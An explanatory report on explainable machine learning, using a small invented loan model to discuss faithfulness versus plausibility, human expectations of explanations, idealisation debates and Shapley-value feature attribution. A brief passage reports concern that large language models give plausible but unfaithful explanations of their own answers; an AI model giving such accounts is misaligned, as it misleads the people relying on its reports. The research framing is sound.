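# Explaining machine-learning predictions: feature attribution, what makes an explanation sensible, and four ways to make models more explainable

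## Models, features and predictions

Explainable machine learning, also called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), is the study of how people can find out why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it gives. The field exists because a model that learns from data can predict well even though nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and often nobody can work out that rule afterwards. Developers want explanations mainly to find faults in their own models, which is by far the most common use according to the textbook chapter *Explainability* (2024). Auditors use explanations to look for unfair treatment, and people affected by a model's decisions may want them too. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, gives the example of a loan applicant rejected by an automated credit-scoring system, who wants to know why, whether the decision was fair, and what could change to bring a different outcome.

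### What a model is

A machine-learning model takes in facts about one case, such as a loan applicant, a patient or an image, and returns a prediction. The case is called an instance, though some writers say "example", "observation" or "data point". A feature is a property that the model takes as input, and a feature value is what that property is for a given instance. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an example about weather and test scores, in which the features are temperature, humidity and pressure, and one instance has the values 15, 47 and 998. The features of an image are usually its pixels, so a model's features may not be the terms a person would use to describe the case.

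Mathematically, a model is a function that maps a feature space, which contains every possible combination of feature values, to a target space, which contains the possible outputs (Guidotti et al., 2018, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*). If *x* is the feature values of one instance and *f* is the model, the prediction is *f*(*x*). The definition does not require *f* to be readable. A five-term formula and a neural network are both functions, though a single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications (Molnar, 2025, *Methods Overview*).

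A learning algorithm produces *f* from training data, which is a table of past instances with the right answer for each, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid. The algorithm fits *f* to match those answers as closely as it can. One question about *f* is how much a missed payment added to a particular applicant's risk. Someone who knows *f* perfectly may still be unable to explain why a missed payment adds that much to anyone's risk, because that depends on the data and the algorithm.

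Many models return a score, which people turn into a decision by setting a threshold. Google's glossary defines the threshold as "a value that a human chooses", not one that training produces. With a threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.9 and 0.7 lead to different decisions. Changing the threshold can change the decisions without changing the model's scores.

### A small loan model

A model small enough to check by hand makes these ideas concrete. The numbers are invented. A lender records three yes/no features of each applicant: low income, high debt, and a missed payment. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the predicted risk of default, in per cent, is

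risk = 10 + 10 × (low income) + 10 × (high debt) + 20 × (missed payment) + 20 × (high debt) × (missed payment).

The last term is zero unless the applicant has both high debt and a missed payment. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is 50 or above. Three yes/no features allow eight profiles.

| Low income | High debt | Missed payment | Predicted risk (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 10 | accept |
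| yes | no | no | 20 | accept |
| no | yes | no | 20 | accept |
| yes | yes | no | 30 | accept |
| no | no | yes | 30 | accept |
| yes | no | yes | 40 | accept |
| no | yes | yes | 60 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 70 | refuse |

Ana has a low income, high debt and a missed payment. Her score is 70 and the lender refuses her.

Income adds 10 points to every score in this table but never changes a decision, because any two profiles that differ only in income fall on the same side of the threshold of 50. If the threshold were 65, income would determine whether an applicant with high debt and a missed payment gets the loan. So income's importance depends on the threshold and on whether the explanation is about the score or the decision.

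The last term of the formula is an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. High debt adds 10 points for someone who has never missed a payment and 30 for someone who has. A missed payment adds 20 points without high debt and 40 with it. Without the last term, the model would be additive, which *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) defines as a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Ana would then score exactly 50 and the lender would still refuse her, but changing any one of her three features, including income, would get her the loan.

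Two features correlate when their values tend to go together in the data, whatever the model does with them. Suppose that, among applicants with no missed payment, 80 per cent of those with low income have high debt, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The low-income group then has an average score of 28 and the others 12. Low income adds exactly 10 points to anybody's score, so the other 6 points of the 16-point gap come from debt. An analyst who compares group averages will wrongly attribute those 6 points to income. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) accordingly lists sensitivity to highly correlated features among the weaknesses of methods that score features by their relevance. Correlation also means that some rows of the table describe very few applicants. The formula returns 20 for an applicant with low income and no debt even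 if the lender has seen almost no such applicants.

### Local and global, built-in and post-hoc

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as "Ana's missed payment counted for more because she also had high debt". A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, such as "The lender refuses everyone with both high debt and a missed payment, and nobody else". Global statements are often averages, and an average can be wrong for every individual. High debt adds 20 points on average over the eight profiles, but it does not add 20 for any applicant.

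The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. A built-in explanation is part of the model's own computation, as when a loan officer reads Ana's 70 points off the formula. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training. Many such procedures don't use the model's internals. Molnar describes their common pattern as sampling data, altering it, collecting the model's predictions for the altered cases, and aggregating the results. An outsider who could only submit applications to the lender could do this exhaustively, since eight queries recover the whole table. With thirty yes/no features, there would be more than a billion profiles, and the outsider would have to sample.

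The two distinctions are independent. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats them as separate axes, but notes that most methods in computational pathology are both post-hoc and local. The line between built-in and post-hoc is also blurry. A linear regression, which multiplies each feature value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, is a standard example of a readable model. But Molnar observes that subtracting from each product its average over the data gives Shapley values, which people usually regard as a post-hoc method for any kind of model.

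### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

Authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes as opposites. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) compares thirteen published accounts of the terms, which differ considerably. Tim Miller equates them. Cynthia Rudin contrasts them. For her, an interpretable model has a form restricted enough for people to use and understand it, whereas "explainable" machine learning uses a second model to account for a black box, which is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Berente and colleagues attribute interpretability to the reader and explainability to the algorithm. Meske and colleagues nearly reverse this, treating interpretability as a characteristic of the system itself.

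Some authors have changed how they use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability". In *Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of his book, Molnar used them interchangeably; by 2025 he called explainability the stronger term, one that requires interpretability and further context. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) distinguishes them differently, with interpretability giving insight into the data and explainability into the model. Zhong sorts the literature into three positions and finds no consensus.

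This report uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably to mean the degree to which a person can understand why a model gives its outputs. Rudin draws a valid distinction between the two, which this report expresses with the terms "built-in" and "post-hoc". A "simple model" is a predictive model small or structured enough for a person to follow its computation directly.

### Why did the lender refuse Ana?

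The question sounds like a single request, but Ana could mean at least four things by it.

She might want to know how much each feature contributed to her score of 70, which is 60 points above the 10 that an applicant with none of the three features receives. Low income accounts for 10 of those 60 points, high debt for 10 and the missed payment for 20. The remaining 20 are added only because she has both high debt and a missed payment. The formula does not assign those 20 to either feature, so any method of feature attribution, which gives each feature one number, needs a rule for dividing them.

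Or she might want the loan, in which case she needs a change that would reverse the decision. Without high debt she would score 40, and without the missed payment 30, and the lender would accept her either way. A higher income would bring her only to 60, which is not enough, even though income contributed to her score. She cannot go back and make the missed payment on time, so the debt is what she can work on. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) links this kind of question to users who seek recourse, and recommends that the answer focus on changes that are small or that the person can make.

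Third, Ana may want the general rule, perhaps because she suspects the lender treated her differently from other people. The rule is that the lender refuses anyone who has both high debt and a missed payment. Her score and income are not part of it.

Finally, she may want a justification, which is a reason why it is right to refuse people on such grounds. The formula shows how the model reached 70, but inspecting it can't justify the refusal. That depends on whether past borrowers like her really did default more often, on the lender's reasons for choosing 50, and on the law. *Explainability* therefore distinguishes justification from explanation, and adds that different justifications can support opposite decisions on the same facts, as happens in court.

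In *Questioning the AI*, Liao and colleagues (2020) compiled a longer list of questions that users ask AI systems and matched them to explanation methods. Besides "why" and "why not", it includes "what if", "how to be that" (what would have to change for a different prediction) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the prediction). In Ana's case, only her income could change without altering the refusal.

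The same divergence occurs outside invented examples. *Explainability* discusses a scorecard, a short list of factors with points attached, that predicts whether a person will be arrested again. It predicts no further arrest for a 26-year-old woman with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour. Her being over 24 and having fewer than five arrests influenced the prediction. The prediction is robust in that it would hold for any age above 24, and regardless of sex or race. It would have been reversed if she had been 23, or if she had had eleven prior arrests. Each of these statements correctly answers a different question about the prediction, and a person who has only one of them may not guess the others. Deciding which answer is better for a given person requires separate criteria.

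### Four approaches

There are four broad ways of making a model more explainable.

- Visualisation means drawing how a model's output varies with its inputs, for instance as a curve or as a heat map over an image.
- Explanation of single instances means accounting for one prediction at a time, by dividing up the score, finding a change that would reverse the decision, or citing a rule or a similar case.
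- Simplification means fitting a simpler model, a surrogate, to imitate the outputs of a complex one, and then reading the surrogate.
- The use of simple models means making the predictor itself readable, so that it needs no stand-in.

These correspond fairly closely to four problems that Guidotti and colleagues distinguish: black box inspection, outcome explanation, model explanation and transparent box design. The first three start from an existing model that people cannot read, while the fourth uses the training data to build a readable model.

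Other surveys divide the field differently. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than fifty surveys to merge their terms. Belle and Papantonis sort post-hoc explanations alone into six types: text, visual, local, by example, by simplification and by feature relevance. These types overlap, as do the four approaches above. For example, LIME, a popular method, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near that instance. Belle and Papantonis class it as simplification, and Molnar classes it as an attribution method. Both are right, because LIME fits a simpler model and gives the user a number for each feature in a single case.

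## What makes an explanation of a prediction sensible

A common definition comes from the chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* in the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, 3rd ed., 2025). Molnar writes that an explanation relates the feature values of an instance to the model's prediction "in a humanly understandable way". Earlier editions had "usually relates", which was reasonable because Molnar also allows similar past cases as explanations, such as a few earlier applicants whose records look like Ana's.

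The definition requires that the relation hold in the model and that a person be able to grasp it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, so it concerns only the model. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, so it depends on the audience, and an unfaithful explanation can be very plausible. Plausibility also differs from understandability, since a person can understand an explanation without believing it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many authors fail to separate faithfulness from plausibility, and that most don't say which one they are testing.

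Papers also use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*. "Fidelity", for example, sometimes means faithfulness and sometimes means only that an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. An explanation can reproduce the outputs without being faithful. Suppose a debt collector has written to every applicant who has both high debt and a missed payment, and to nobody else. The rule "the lender refuses people who have had a collector's letter" would then match every decision, although the model has no information about letters.

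### Four hard cases

Suppose the lender tells Ana that it refused her because her risk was 70. That is true, but it contains none of her feature values, and she still doesn't know why her risk was 70. The definition easily rules out this answer. It is harder to rule out an explanation that repeats the prediction in a less obvious form. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found this problem in a family of text classifiers in which one component selects words from a text and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predicting component received no other input. But the selecting component could mark words near the beginning of a text for one class and near the end for another. The predicting component could then predict the class from the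 position of the words and ignore their meaning.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether it could happen, they trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. On film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent, it was right 54 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on which system produced the highlights. On news articles in four classes, where chance is 25 per cent, it was right 35 to 42 per cent of the time. The patterns therefore carried some information about the model's decision, but the experiment did not establish that the predicting components used it.

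A printout of every weight in a neural network is completely faithful but unreadable, whereas the loan formula is just as complete and fits on one line. Some people can take in more than others, and Molnar calls comprehensibility "the elephant in the room" because it is so important and so hard to measure. One way to measure it is to count the features or rules in an explanation. Another is to test whether people who have read the explanation can predict what the model will do.

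Now suppose the lender tells Ana that it refused her because of her low income. She would understand this and probably believe it, but it is false, since her income made no difference to the refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more serious case in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

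Systems that write their explanations in prose are especially prone to giving plausible explanations that aren't faithful to the model's computation. A text generator trained on explanations written by people learns to produce similar text, but nothing in that training ties the text to the predicting model's computation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about large language models that explain their own answers. It suggests that training them on human preferences may make their explanations less faithful, and notes that most evaluations of such explanations assess plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem".

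An explanation can also be accurate and still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran, whose writer was disappointed only that the film was so short. A classifier marks the review as negative. One component of the classifier selects words, and another makes the prediction from them. The selecting component has learned a correlation between "Iran" and negative reviews, but it passes on only the word "disappointed". Highlighting "disappointed" accurately shows what the predicting component received, but a reader will conclude that "Iran" made no difference, even though changing it to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require that an explanation be faithful and that the model work the way people will assume it does when they see the explanation. They propose making the prediction from the full text first, then looking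 for words that lead to the same prediction on their own. The highlighted words are then presented as evidence for the decision, but not necessarily all of it.

The last hard case is a clear attribution to features that nobody understands. Suppose the lender had compressed two hundred facts about each applicant into ten numbers before training the model. An attribution might correctly show that component 4 added 30 points to Ana's score, but neither she nor the lender would know what component 4 was. Molnar therefore treats how understandable the features are as part of how understandable the explanation is. One remedy is to explain the prediction in different terms from those the model uses, such as patches of an image instead of single pixels. Another is to name the component. But calling component 4 "financial stress" adds the claim that it rises and falls with financial stress, which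 somebody has to check.

An explanation of a prediction is sensible if it connects the instance's feature values to the prediction in terms the recipient can use, and if what the recipient will take it to mean is true of the model.

### Why plausibility is not part of the definition

Plausibility should not be a criterion for a sensible explanation, even though an explanation that convinces nobody seems like a failure. Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability* describes a model trained on hospital records that predicted pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, although doctors know that asthma is a risk factor. The model had learned a real pattern, because hospitals treated asthma patients earlier and more aggressively, but it had no features describing that treatment. Researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model. A method designed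 to give doctors convincing explanations might have left out asthma because its effect contradicted what they knew, even though they needed to see it.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people explain things for many reasons, including to persuade. Someone who asks for an explanation of a prediction usually wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it is right. If the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes an unintentional mistake look more like deliberate deception.

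Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't test its faithfulness, because if they knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Researchers have devised tests of faithfulness that avoid human judgement, such as deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes.

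Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will find a method that is faithful without exception. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and for some inputs the loss will matter. Critics have found counterexamples to many methods, but Jacovi and Goldberg consider this search unproductive. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

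### What people expect from an explanation

Many researchers in explainable AI have relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) argues that they are poorly placed to judge, because the people who understand a model best are not the ones who need it explained. Miller surveyed more than 200 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social. The 2019 journal version adds that causes explain better than probabilities do.

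"Contrastive" means that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil, which often goes unstated. Ana's question is probably "Why did the lender refuse me rather than accept me?", but she may also be comparing herself with a particular person. If a friend with a low income and a missed payment got a loan because he had little debt and scored only 40, the answer is Ana's debt. If the friend has a low income and high debt but has never missed a payment, the answer is her missed payment. And if Ana wants to know why she scored 70 when somebody else scored 60, the answer is her income, which made no difference to the refusal. All three answers are faithful to the formula, and which one is relevant depends on the foil Ana has in mind.

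Selection means that people expect to hear one or two causes out of many, and they tend to prefer abnormal ones. *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter from the second edition of Molnar's book, gives the example of a student who fails a course after not studying and being asked questions the student could not answer. If the teacher questions 95 students out of 100, people will blame the lack of study, but if the teacher questions only 2 in 100, they will blame the questioning. Similarly, if most of the lender's applicants have high debt and few have missed a payment, the natural explanation of Ana's refusal is the missed payment. If missed payments are common and high debt is rare, the natural explanation is the debt. The lender's formula is the same in both situations, and in both Ana would get the loan if either the missed payment or the high debt were absent.

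The finding about probabilities concerns answers such as "70 per cent of people like you default". Ana can fairly ask what puts her in that group. A causal answer would be that her missed payment added 40 points because she also had high debt. The missed payment is a cause only in the sense that changing that input changes the model's output. The lender's answer doesn't show whether missed payments cause people to default, though Ana may not notice this.

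Finally, explanations are social, because people tailor them to what the listener already believes. Ana knows about her debt and her missed payment, but she probably doesn't know that the model adds 20 points for the combination, so that is the useful thing to tell her. A developer or an auditor would need a different explanation. The person explaining and the listener may also want different things. Miller observes that if the purpose of an explanation is to create trust, persuading someone that a decision was correct might "in some case" matter more than giving the true cause. For example, a lender who wanted to avoid an argument might well mention Ana's income instead.

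Miller's evidence is mostly about how people explain things to each other, and a preference for short explanations doesn't prove that people learn more from them. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) still reach the same conclusion about algorithms, that explanations of why a model did something should be contrastive, selective and interactive.

### Where selection conflicts with faithfulness

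Suppose the lender tells Ana, "We refused you because you missed a payment." This is correct when her application is compared with the same one without the missed payment. But the explanation omits a condition, so Ana may infer that the lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment, which is false for two of the four profiles in the table. She may also decide that reducing her debt is pointless, although that is the one change that would get her the loan.

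Molnar's *Human-friendly Explanations* advises giving one to three reasons, even if the world is more complex, but Molnar calls it disturbing that selectiveness seems to matter more to people than truthfulness. The chapter makes an exception for people who are debugging a model or are legally required to list every factor, because they need a complete account of the causes, whether or not it is pleasant to hear.

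The conflict is easy to resolve for Ana, because "You had both high debt and a missed payment, and either one alone would have been acceptable" is short and leaves out nothing that affected the decision. With thirty interacting features, there may be no such sentence. The explainer must then choose what to omit, and the best guide is what the recipient will infer from the omission. Leaving out Ana's income is harmless if she wants to understand the decision, but it misleads her if she is trying to work out her score.

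### Does an explanation have to be true?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the problem goes deeper than careless omissions. Their argument against simplified explanations has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An explanation gives a person understanding of a model only if it is true of the model.
2. An explanation that is simpler than the model is false of it somewhere.
3. Therefore a simplified explanation gives no understanding, though it may give the feeling of it.

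An explanation can leave things out without stating anything false. "Without the missed payment, you would have scored 30" omits nearly everything about the loan model and is exactly true. Cynthia Rudin has argued that simplified explanations are false somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. Her argument holds for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but not for every explanation. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar similarly distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which report the model's actual predictions for changed inputs, from the attribution methods SHAP and LIME, which are themselves a kind of model placed on top of the original. SHAP and LIME may therefore be less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

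Other philosophers reject the premise that only truths give understanding. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas with a model in which molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. Real molecules take up space and attract each other, but students who learn the model still understand gases better. Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Will Fleisher has argued that post-hoc explanations are idealised models of the systems they explain, and can therefore give real understanding even of systems that work quite differently. According to Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Andrés Páez also accepts that strict truth is a doubtful requirement if idealisations are allowed. Emily Sullivan agrees that an explanation is not defective merely because it is false.

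The loan model can show what this defence achieves. Here is an idealisation of it that drops the interaction:

risk ≈ 5 + 10 × (low income) + 20 × (high debt) + 30 × (missed payment).

The simplified formula's scores are off by 5 points for all eight profiles, but its decisions are all correct. Someone who wants to know which applicants the lender refuses can use it safely. But it puts the effect of high debt on Ana's score at 20 points when the effect is actually 30, and it doesn't show that debt and missed payments reinforce each other. If the lender moved the threshold from 50 to 58, the formula would also accept applicants with high debt and a missed payment but not a low income, whom the real model would still refuse.

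An explanation need not be strictly true, but calling it an idealisation isn't enough to justify its inaccuracies. Physicists know what the gas model leaves out and at what pressures the omissions matter, whereas people who receive an explanation of a loan decision generally don't know what it leaves out or when that matters. Sullivan argues in *SIDEs* (2024) that researchers need to test whether each method's distortions are successful idealisations or deceptive ones, and that leading attribution and counterfactual methods have failings as idealisations.

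### From the model to the world

So far we have considered whether an explanation is true of the model. Scientists who train models on their data often also want to learn about whatever produced the data. Freiesleben therefore distinguishes explanations of the model from explanations of the phenomenon it models.

Oh and Jin argue that scientists can't infer how a real process works from an explanation of a model that predicts it, even under ideal conditions. Let *f* be the real process, *h* a model trained to predict its outcomes, and *g* an explanation of *h*. The model is reliable if its predictions agree with the outcomes of *f*, and the explanation is faithful if it correctly describes *h*. Scientists check reliability by comparing outcomes and faithfulness by examining the model. Neither check uses information about how *f* works inside, so a model that works as the world does and a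 model that reaches the same outcomes by another route could both pass, however strict the checks. To tell them apart, a scientist needs something else, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

The asthma model fits this pattern. It had learned a real regularity in the data, and researchers could read what it had learned, but asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. In the lender's case, suppose losing a job causes people both to miss payments and to default. The model could predict defaults well from missed payments, and an explanation could faithfully report this. But removing a missed payment from someone's record would lower their risk score without making them more likely to repay.

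One reply is that reliable prediction is enough for knowledge. Oh and Jin accept that a scientist may have good reason to believe a model's output without knowing how the model reached it, but they deny that reliable prediction supports claims about mechanism. Sullivan replies that a model can be useful without resembling its target, provided there is a justified way to translate facts about the model into claims about the world. Sullivan thinks a neural network, like other highly idealised models, can show how something might work. Oh and Jin agree that a model can suggest hypotheses, but they point out that the justification for the translation comes from outside the model, and that even a hypothesis needs some outside support before it is worth testing. Sullivan's position and theirs both require independent evidence about the phenomenon.

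### Whether explanation is the right goal

Zachary Lipton has questioned whether "interpretability" has a single meaning. People ask for it because they want to trust a model, find causes in observational data, satisfy a legal right to an explanation, or get more useful information out of the model. Lipton argues that these aims arise where accuracy on test data does not capture what people want. A method that serves one aim may be useless for another, so readers learn little from a claim that a method is "interpretable" unless its author also says what it is for.

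In reply, Molnar effectively agrees. *Goals of Interpretability* treats interpretability as a means of improving a model, justifying it and its predictions, and discovering insights. Molnar admits that researchers rarely state which of these goals their methods serve, and that the book had no chapter on these goals before the third edition.

Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that if interpretability is only a means to ends such as justification and avoiding discrimination, people should pursue those ends directly, and in many cases they can do so without interpreting anything. The lender could check whether about 70 per cent of applicants with a score of 70 default. An auditor could compare refusal and default rates across groups. Neither check requires looking at the formula. On this view, people who talk of a "black box problem" confuse one possible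 solution, interpretability, with the problem, which discourages them from looking for other solutions.

Krishnan's argument works well where the end is easy to measure and the system has a long record. Nobody needs an explanation of how a sorting machine reads the address on an envelope, for example. The asthma model is a harder case for the argument because shortcuts of that kind often leave a model's measured accuracy unharmed and sometimes improve it. The model could therefore have passed a check on outcomes while hospitals used it to send asthma patients home. A defender of Krishnan could answer that doctors might have caught the fault by comparing predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. But someone would have had to think of testing asthma, whereas people could find the problem by reading the model even if they didn't already suspect it.

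Individual cases are another difficulty, because Ana cannot use statistics about groups to contest her refusal or to learn what to change. The lender could run her application again with only her debt lowered, find that the model approves it, and tell her that she would get the loan with less debt. This doesn't require looking inside the model. Krishnan could therefore say it meets her need without interpretability, but most researchers in the field would call it a counterfactual explanation.

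## Feature attribution: dividing a prediction among its features

A feature attribution always depends on a comparison. Ana's score of 70 is high relative to some other score. The reference, or baseline, is the case or set of cases that supplies this other score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore define an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature *i* to the prediction for an instance *x* relative to a reference *x*′. They point out that people assign blame the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause.

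Most methods aim for completeness, which means that the contributions add up to the difference between the two predictions:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes completeness as the closest thing the field has to a universal target. Completeness matters most when people use the number itself, for example when an insurer sets a premium from a model's output. But it is a weak requirement on its own. If the reference scores 10, an attribution that gave all 60 of Ana's extra points to her low income would satisfy it.

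### Why changing one feature at a time fails

The obvious method is to change one feature and see how the score changes. Suppose the reference is an applicant with none of the three features, who scores 10. Ana scores 70, so there are 60 points to explain. She would score 60 without low income, 40 without high debt and 30 without the missed payment, so removing each feature on its own gives contributions of 10, 30 and 40, which add up to 80. Adding each feature on its own to the reference gives 10, 10 and 20, which add up to only 40.

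Both totals are wrong because of the 20-point interaction between high debt and the missed payment. Removing either feature removes those 20 points, so the first method counts them twice. Adding either feature alone doesn't add them, so the second method leaves them out. If the formula had no interaction, both methods would give 10, 10 and 20.

Removal can also make important features look irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of "1 OR 1", which equals 1 if at least one of its values is 1. Hiding either value leaves the result unchanged, so the removal method gives both a score of zero, although the result is 1 only because of them.

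For Ana, averaging the two methods gives 10, 20 and 30, which add up to 60. This works only because her score has no interaction among all three features. Suppose a different lender added 60 points for having all three features and nothing otherwise. Removal would give each feature 60 and addition would give each 0, so the averages would be 30 each and add up to 90 instead of 60. A general solution must also include each feature's effect when only some of the others are present.

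### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a solution to the game-theory problem of dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. When his solution is applied to a model, the participants are the features. A coalition *S* is a set of features, and its value *v*(*S*) is the prediction with only those features present, minus the reference prediction. In Ana's case, the value is 10 for high debt alone, 50 for high debt and the missed payment together, and 60 for all three features.

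A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Three features have six possible orders. Low income always adds 10 points. High debt adds 10 if it comes before the missed payment and 30 if it comes after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the average for high debt is 20. The missed payment adds 20 if it comes before high debt and 40 if it comes after, for an average of 30. The Shapley values of 10, 20 and 30 add up to 60 because the contributions in each order add up to 60.

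With *n* features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition *S* that doesn't contain feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds to the coalition. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. High debt, for example, can join four coalitions. It adds 10 to the empty one and 10 to low income, with weights of 1/3 and 1/6. It adds 30 to the missed payment and 30 to the other two features together, with weights of 1/6 and 1/3. The weighted sum is 20, as before.

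Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the value of the full coalition, which for a model is completeness.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same contribution.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two.

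The proof starts by breaking any value function into simple pieces, each of which equals a fixed amount when every feature in a particular group is present and zero otherwise. Ana's formula already has this form. It adds 10 for low income, 10 for high debt, 20 for a missed payment, and another 20 for high debt and a missed payment together. In that last piece, income is a dummy and gets nothing. High debt and the missed payment are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts, and efficiency makes those amounts 10 each. Additivity then requires summing each feature's amounts across the pieces, which gives 10 for income, 10 + 10 = 20 for high debt, and 20 + 10 = 30 for the missed payment. Every value function breaks down into such pieces in exactly one way, so the axioms determine every feature's attribution.

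How convincing this is depends on the axioms. The loan formula doesn't assign half of the 20 shared points to the debt. Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend the equal split by arguing that the interaction wouldn't exist without every feature involved, so all of them are equally responsible. Ordinary people seem to agree, at least in simple cases. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a small model in which having both a fever and a cough raised a patient's risk of disease from an average of 20 to 80. Asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, the participants most often chose an equal split. This is evidence that people find the rule fair, but it doesn't show anything about how a model works.

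Dropping an axiom allows other rules, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight instead of weighting coalitions by orders of arrival. For Ana it also gives 10, 20 and 30. But for the lender that adds 60 points only when all three features are present, it gives each feature 15, because each feature adds 60 points to only one of the four coalitions it could join. These values total 45 instead of 60, so the Banzhaf value is not complete.

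### From game theory to SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions from any classifier, and they needed a way to avoid going through every coalition. Their method estimates a feature's contribution by repeating the following steps:

1. Choose a random order of the features and a random case from the feature space.
2. Copy the explained instance's values into that case for every feature that comes earlier in the order than the feature of interest.
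3. Get the model's prediction for this mixed case, both with and without the instance's value for the feature of interest.
4. Record the difference.

The average of the recorded differences approaches the Shapley value. When predictions range from 0 to 1, it takes about 65,000 samples per feature in the worst case for 99 per cent of estimates to be within 0.01 of the true value. In tests on small artificial datasets, about a thousand samples gave a fairly low error. A dataset with 279 features was too large for the method, and explaining a single prediction from one of the models took more than an hour on a laptop.

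They also compare an instance with the average prediction over all possible cases, counting each case equally, rather than with the applicant who has none of the three features. The average of the eight loan scores is 35, which leaves 35 of Ana's points to explain. Her Shapley values become 5 for income, 12.5 for debt and 17.5 for the missed payment. These values are smaller because each feature is already present in half of the reference cases.

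Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach the name by which most people now know it, SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". They observed that six existing methods all explain a prediction with the same kind of formula,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

in which zᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. The methods differ in how they choose the numbers φᵢ. Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy requires the formula to give the model's actual prediction when every feature is present. Missingness requires an absent feature to get zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution doesn't fall.

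Consistency takes the place of additivity, which helps anyone who doubts that fairness requires additivity. Lundberg and colleagues show what can happen without consistency. In their first model, the risk is 80 if a patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. The second model adds 10 points for a cough, so a cough matters more. An older method for decision trees follows the patient down the tree and credits each question with the change in the average prediction. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives the cough 40 points in the first model but only 25 in the second, because the second tree asks about the cough first. The cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

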